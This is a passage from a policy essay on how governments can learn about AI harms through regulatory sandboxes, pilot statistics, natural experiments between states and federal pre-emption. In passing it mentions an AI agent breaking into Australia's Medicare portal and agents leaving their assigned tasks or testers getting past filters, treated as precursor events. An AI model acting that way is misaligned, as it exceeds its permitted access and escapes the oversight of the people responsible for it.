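- **A question fixed in advance.** Officials should decide before the test which harm they will count and how much of it would make them stop. Otherwise it is easy to call almost any result a success.
- **A comparison group.** In Utah, similar schools that received the chatbot a year later could have served.
- **Enough cases.** A few dozen users can reveal a confusing screen but not an uncommon injury.
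- **Published results.** If publication needs the firm's consent, as with EU exit reports, firms with bad results have the most reason to refuse.
- **An end date.** After a trial of ten years, which the SANDBOX Act would allow, a product may be hard to withdraw.

A pilot can tighten a rule as well as loosen it. For example, van Wijnbergen and Willems propose that a climate sceptic try a temporary emissions cut as an experiment.

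### What a harmless pilot rules out

Suppose each use of a product has an independent probability p of causing harm. The chance of no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a pilot with n uses and no harm rules out, at 95% confidence, only harm rates above about 3/n.

| Uses without any harm | Highest rate still plausible | Harms at that rate in 10 million uses |
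|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

If people record only one harm in five, the limit rises to 15/n. Repeated use by the same people also provides less evidence than it seems to. If a chatbot is dangerous only to a few vulnerable students, 300 students who each have 100 conversations count as 300 cases, not 30,000.

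A pilot must be much larger to detect harms that also happen without the product. Suppose 10% of students are severely distressed without a chatbot and 11% are with one. A trial would need about 14,700 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few school pilots are likely to be that large.

The method fails for rare catastrophes. If a system is used a billion times a year and a government would accept at most one catastrophe a century, the acceptable rate is one in 100 billion uses. Confirming that the system meets this standard would take 300 billion uses without a catastrophe, or 300 years. A sandbox with a million harmless uses rules out only rates above three in a million, so there could still be up to 3,000 catastrophes a year. Collecting more cases doesn't solve this, because ruling out any rate this way takes enough uses to expect three catastrophes at that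 rate.

A pilot can still provide evidence about catastrophes by counting more frequent events that come before them, such as an agent leaving its assigned task or a determined tester getting past a filter. The sandbox cannot show how likely such an event is to end in disaster, so somebody must judge that. The limited test that Guerreiro and colleagues propose has the same weakness.

### Volunteers and capture

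Firms that apply to a sandbox are probably more careful than those that stay away, and regulators then select the most careful applicants. The FCA, for instance, asks for a well-developed testing plan and safeguards for customers. Suppose half the firms in a market are careful and cause harm in 0.1% of uses, while the rest cause it in 1%. A sandbox with only careful firms would show a harm rate of 0.1%, while the rate across the market would be 0.55%.

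Choosing participants by lottery from qualified applicants would give a fair comparison group, but it would provide no information about firms that never applied. A regulator can fill that gap by requiring incident reports from the whole market. Volunteer bias also matters less when a sandbox reveals harm, because if careful firms cause harm under supervision, other firms are likely to do worse. Sandbox results are therefore better evidence of danger than of safety.

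The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that uneven resources across member states could lead AI developers to pick the less stringent sandboxes. Authorities that want to attract firms would then have a reason to ask fewer questions.

This is one route to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. A case officer who has spent six months helping a firm may also want the firm to succeed, and ministers who launched a scheme to promote growth will not welcome a finding that the scheme hurt people. Some critics, including Hester Peirce, a US financial regulator quoted by Cornelli and colleagues, have feared instead that officials who run a sandbox would become gatekeepers and slow innovation.

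Cruz tells critics of his bill that a sandbox is "not a free pass", and firms in it could still face civil lawsuits. Lawsuits deter some harm, but regulators learn from them slowly. Capture could be addressed more directly by having people who neither chose nor advised the firms do the evaluation, and letting them publish without the firms' consent. Some firms would then refuse to take part. Firms are more likely to accept these terms if the rule they would otherwise face is expensive to follow, so a government that already has demanding rules can ask for better evidence in exchange for relaxing them.

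## Differing national and state laws as natural experiments

Regulators who run a sandbox choose which firms face different rules, but legislatures create similar differences without planning to whenever one state or country passes a law that its neighbours lack. Researchers can use these differences as natural experiments to estimate a law's effects. A government that only reads their results learns passively, at almost no cost. But the method requires that someone measured the harm before the law took effect and that some places were unaffected by the law, and AI laws rarely meet either condition.

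### How differing laws yield an estimate

The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in a place that passes a new law to the change in a place that does not. For example, if one state passed a law against voice-cloning fraud and its neighbour did not, researchers could compare how the rate of that fraud changed in each state.

| Reports of fraud per 100,000 people | Before | After | Change |
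|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 50 | 56 | +6 |
| State without the law | 40 | 52 | +12 |

Fraud rose by 6 in the state with the law and by 12 in the neighbouring state, so the estimated effect of the law is 6 − 12 = −6. Both simple comparisons make the law look like a failure, because fraud rose after the law and stayed higher than in the neighbouring state.

This estimate is correct only if fraud reports would have risen by 12 in both states without the law, an assumption called parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but researchers can check whether fraud reports in the two states rose and fell together in earlier years. If reports in the first state would have risen by only 8 without the law, the law prevented 2 reports instead of 6.

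A law can also change what share of incidents get reported. Suppose it reduces actual frauds from 100 to 90 but makes victims more willing to come forward, so the share they report rises from 50% to 60%. Reports then go up from 50 to 54. Laws that require companies to report AI incidents will almost certainly raise the share reported too.

States often pass similar laws at different dates, which economists call staggered adoption. This gives researchers more comparisons, but some of them are misleading. Suppose a law prevents 6 frauds in its first year and 12 in its second, and state B adopts it a year after state A. In B's first year, the law prevents 6 more frauds than the year before in both states, so a researcher who uses A as the comparison wrongly concludes that B's law did nothing. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing B only with states that have no such law yet.

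*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) applies the method to state laws on AI-generated campaign material. It tests whether candidates whose elections fell after their state's law took effect used less AI content than candidates in the same state before the law and comparable candidates elsewhere in the same year. Similar laws may work better in some states than in others. *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (2026) develops a way to estimate a policy's effect separately for each state and tries it on minimum wages.

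### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the system. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Programmers in nearby countries kept access. GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, records what its users do each day.

Within three weeks of Italy's block on ChatGPT, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that the output of Italian developers had fallen by about 50% in the first two working days. They measured output by releases, or finished versions of a program, which developers in their sample published on only about 2.4% of days. Of the 16 effects estimated in the paper's main table, this was the only one that differed clearly from zero, and about one test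 in 20 gives such a result by chance.

A year later, the same two economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a larger study of more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. This time they found no clear effect on overall output. On a typical day about 23% of users did some productive work, and the block changed that share by somewhere between −0.9 and +2.1 percentage points. Less experienced users became about two percentage points more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users closed slightly fewer reported problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, but cannot rule out that the chatbot had simply distracted them.

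The second study is more reliable, because it checks for earlier trends, repeats the analysis for periods without a block and corrects for testing many outcomes. But it covers only four working days. Italians could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and many evaded the block, judging by a jump in searches for tools that hide a user's location. *Beyond Code* (2025) covers a longer period by comparing Italian programmers with French and Portuguese ones before, during and after the block. This is useful because a real effect should appear when a block starts and reverse when it ends.

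All these estimates concern programming. The authority acted to protect personal data, and none of the three papers measures whether it did.

### Europe's privacy law and the missing comparison group

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store and concluded that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and the number of new ones to fall by 47%.

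Janßen and colleagues could not find a comparison group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared. In six countries outside the EU, including Japan, India and Israel, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Difference-in-differences would therefore give an effect close to zero. Either the law had little effect, or it affected developers everywhere, since it protects EU residents wherever the developer is based. They conclude that "the world lacks untreated regions", and rely mainly on the timing of the changes.

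Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) offered Google's own purge as another explanation for the disappearing apps. In December 2017, Google announced that it would remove outdated apps, and its store lost about 117,000 apps in a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop. Janßen and colleagues point out that apps with access to sensitive data and apps with few updates were more likely to disappear, but Google's purge would have produced the same pattern because it removed apps that broke its privacy rules as well as outdated ones.

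Apple's store also received about half as many new apps, which makes it harder to blame the fall on Google, though something else could still have affected both stores at once. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the law and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These answers confirm that the law reduced the number of apps, but suggest that the effect was smaller than the headline figures. However, the survey did not include developers who had left the business.

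The benefits are even less certain. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as location access, fell from about 50% to 44%, but most of that fall continued an earlier trend. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the value they get from apps, and leave policymakers to weigh the value of privacy.

### New York City's hiring audits

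New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and applies to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

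For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. An outsider cannot tell whether the rest broke the law, used no AI hiring software, or decided that their software fell outside the law's definition. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller judged the city's enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

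*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examines the existing reports. These are a poor guide to the whole market, because employers with bad ratios have the most reason to decide that the law does not cover them. To find out whether the law reduced discrimination, researchers would need selection rates from before July 2023 and from employers in other cities, neither of which the law requires.

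| Law | Comparison | What researchers measured | What they did not measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | Programmers in nearby countries | Programming output | Whether personal data became safer |
| GDPR | Before and after only | Apps leaving and entering the store, permissions requested | Misuse of personal data |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | None | Published audits and notices | Discrimination in hiring |
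| State laws on AI in campaigns | Other states, and the same state before its law | Use of AI content | Whether voters were misled |

A law's costs are easier to study than the harm it prevents, because costs appear quickly in existing records, while prevented harm shows up only if someone was already counting such harm.

Evidence on costs is still useful. In the invented example of an AI rule that costs 40, suppose instead that the cost is equally likely to be 10 or 70. Without further evidence, the government would adopt the rule, because its average cost of 40 is less than the expected harm of 60 from never regulating. If the government first learns the cost from another state's experience, it adopts the rule when the cost is 10 and otherwise accepts the expected harm of 60. Its expected loss falls from 40 to 35, though it has learned nothing about whether AI is dangerous.

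### Why the method suits advanced AI badly

Very few companies develop the most advanced systems. If there were five and a law covered one of them, that company would have the fewest incidents one time in five by chance alone. Even if a law covered three of six companies and all three did better than all the others, chance would produce this result one time in 20.

Companies also tend to release one version of a model for a whole country or the whole world, so one state's law can protect users in other states. The more it does, the smaller the effect a comparison between states will show. Suppose a state requires a safeguard that prevents 10 incidents per million users, and companies find it simplest to give the same safeguard to 90% of users elsewhere. Incidents fall by 10 per million in that state and by 9 per million in the others, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of 1 per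 million. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about 100 times as much data.

AI agents can also cause harm outside the country where their owners are based. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal belonged to a California company, so a count of incidents by location would have included the break-in in Australia's total but not California's.

The method works better for laws on how people use AI locally. Texas now requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI to interact with them (Associated Press, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026). Researchers could compare patients in Texas with those in neighbouring states, because a clinic in Oklahoma has no reason to follow the Texas rule.

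### Why states experiment too little

In 1932 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis compared a state to a laboratory, because it could try a new policy without risk to the other states. Callander and Harstad (2012), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, point out that this idea assumes states do not free-ride on one another's experiments and that what works in one state is useful to the others.

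The legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman questioned the first assumption in 1980. Suppose a trial of an AI rule would cost a state 12, and the result would be worth 15 to each of the 50 states, or 750 in all. A state would run the trial if it expected no other state to do so, but it would rather copy another state's result. If all the states decide at once and reason alike, each is willing to run the trial only while the chance that another state will do it is 20% or less. There is then about an 80% chance that nobody runs it. With only two states, the chance is 64%, so having more states makes the problem worse.

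Free-riding can also distort which policies states try. In Callander and Harstad's (2015) model, states would do best to try similar policies, so that each could use the others' results. Instead, they choose policies that differ too much, because a policy that suits other states poorly is less likely to be copied, which gives those states more reason to run their own trials.

They propose that the central government let states experiment first and impose a common policy afterwards. States would compete to have their version adopted, which gives them a reason to experiment and to choose a policy others would accept. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) gives the example of American health insurance, where the federal government eventually adopted the main elements of a reform Massachusetts had tried.

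American states had one AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). But they neglect to measure the effects of these laws. Legislators get credit for passing a law, while the benefit of a good evaluation goes mostly to other states. *Regulating AI* also reports that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and 18 had published reports, but the reports focused on benefits and covered risks briefly and in little detail. A state that has not said which harm it expects a law to reduce is unlikely to have measured that harm beforehand. Wiseman and Owen find a similar gap in older fields such as farming, education and welfare, where federal agencies designed and largely ran the rigorous experiments.

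### Joining international rules early

Countries face a similar choice over binding international rules on AI. A country that joins early bears the cost of compliance while the others watch, so each has a reason to let another go first. Callander and Harstad's remedy could work here too. If countries agreed in advance to adopt a common standard after a trial period, based on whichever national version had worked best, an early mover's own rules might become the standard.

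Countries that waited to join could learn from early joiners what the rules cost and whether officials could enforce them. But they would not learn whether the rules made advanced AI safer if no leading developer operated in the early joiners' countries. And if the harm crossed borders, early joiners would suffer about as many incidents as everyone else. A country that refused to join until the members were visibly safer might then wait forever, even if the rules would work once enough countries had adopted them.

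In a treaty, as with national laws, a review date and a right to withdraw would preserve some option value. The treaty could also set different starting dates for its members, as long as their governments first agreed on what to count.

### The dispute over federal pre-emption

The US Congress could end much of the variation between states by pre-empting their AI laws (overriding them with federal law). It had not done so by early December 2026, although the Trump administration and its allies had tried several ways to achieve pre-emption.

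| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Proposal to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years | Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order creates a task force to sue states and withholds some broadband funding from those with "onerous" AI laws | Task force began in January; the official review of state laws had stalled by May |
| March 2026 | White House asks Congress to stop states regulating AI development | Recommendation only |
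| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws | Proposal only |
| 2026 | FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on AI developers in three areas | Not passed; its sponsors are from both parties |

Supporters of pre-emption want to lower costs. *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, complained of "50 different state regulatory regimes". In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), the technology lobbyist Matt Schruers said that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He added that small firms suffer most and may withdraw from difficult states.

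On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy" and said that three years, the length of one proposed freeze on state laws, was "a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler, head of the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Butler (2025) wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that there was no evidence that AI companies were unable to comply with existing state laws.

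The invented AI rule can be used to estimate roughly how much the evidence from differing state laws is worth. Waiting costs 50 − 20q, where q is the chance that conclusive evidence arrives. If comparisons between states raised q from 0.5 to 0.7, waiting would cost 36 instead of 40, so the evidence would be worth up to 4 in extra compliance costs. The real increase in q is probably much smaller, because studies so far have produced little evidence about whether AI is dangerous. A better argument for state laws is that they protect people, or that they help us learn what a rule costs.

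The amount of evidence pre-emption would destroy also depends on the kind of law. Comparisons between states are most informative for laws on local use, and the White House framework and the FRONTIER Act would both leave states some power over use. The Act would bar new state duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). We would learn little about these duties by comparing states, but one state's disclosure law can inform the whole country. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report some incidents. Pre-emption would therefore do little harm to learning if federal duties were at least as strong, but considerable harm if they were weaker.

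An earlier draft by the Act's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, did include such duties. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and admit independent auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Both these requirements and the freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

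Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Trahan has since proposed a federal minimum that lets stricter state laws stand. That would leave researchers some variation to study above the minimum, but they could not learn whether a weaker rule would have worked as well. Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may act faster than Congress.

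Callander and Harstad's model supports letting states experiment before Congress sets a common rule. The main state laws on advanced AI are very new, and New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, so pre-emption that year would come before they had produced much evidence. But Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argues in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that pre-emption becomes harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep adding different laws.

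### Colorado's unfinished experiment

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination in 2024. It would have required companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess their systems for it. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, which gave researchers almost two years to collect data from Colorado and its neighbours. In August 2025 the legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026.

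Colorado's law never took effect in its original form. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. Butler's organisation says the new version drops many of the safety and testing requirements. Researchers can still study the effects of notices, but they have lost the most promising American opportunity to learn whether a duty to test for bias reduces discrimination.

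Colorado's law may even have imposed costs without giving researchers any chance to measure a benefit. Companies that prepared for it spent money before May 2026, much as app developers launched fewer products before the GDPR took effect. A researcher who compared Colorado with its neighbours could find that spending, but not the effect of requirements that never applied. Strict laws are also more likely than mild ones to attract lawsuits and amendments, so the state laws that last long enough to evaluate will probably be the milder ones.
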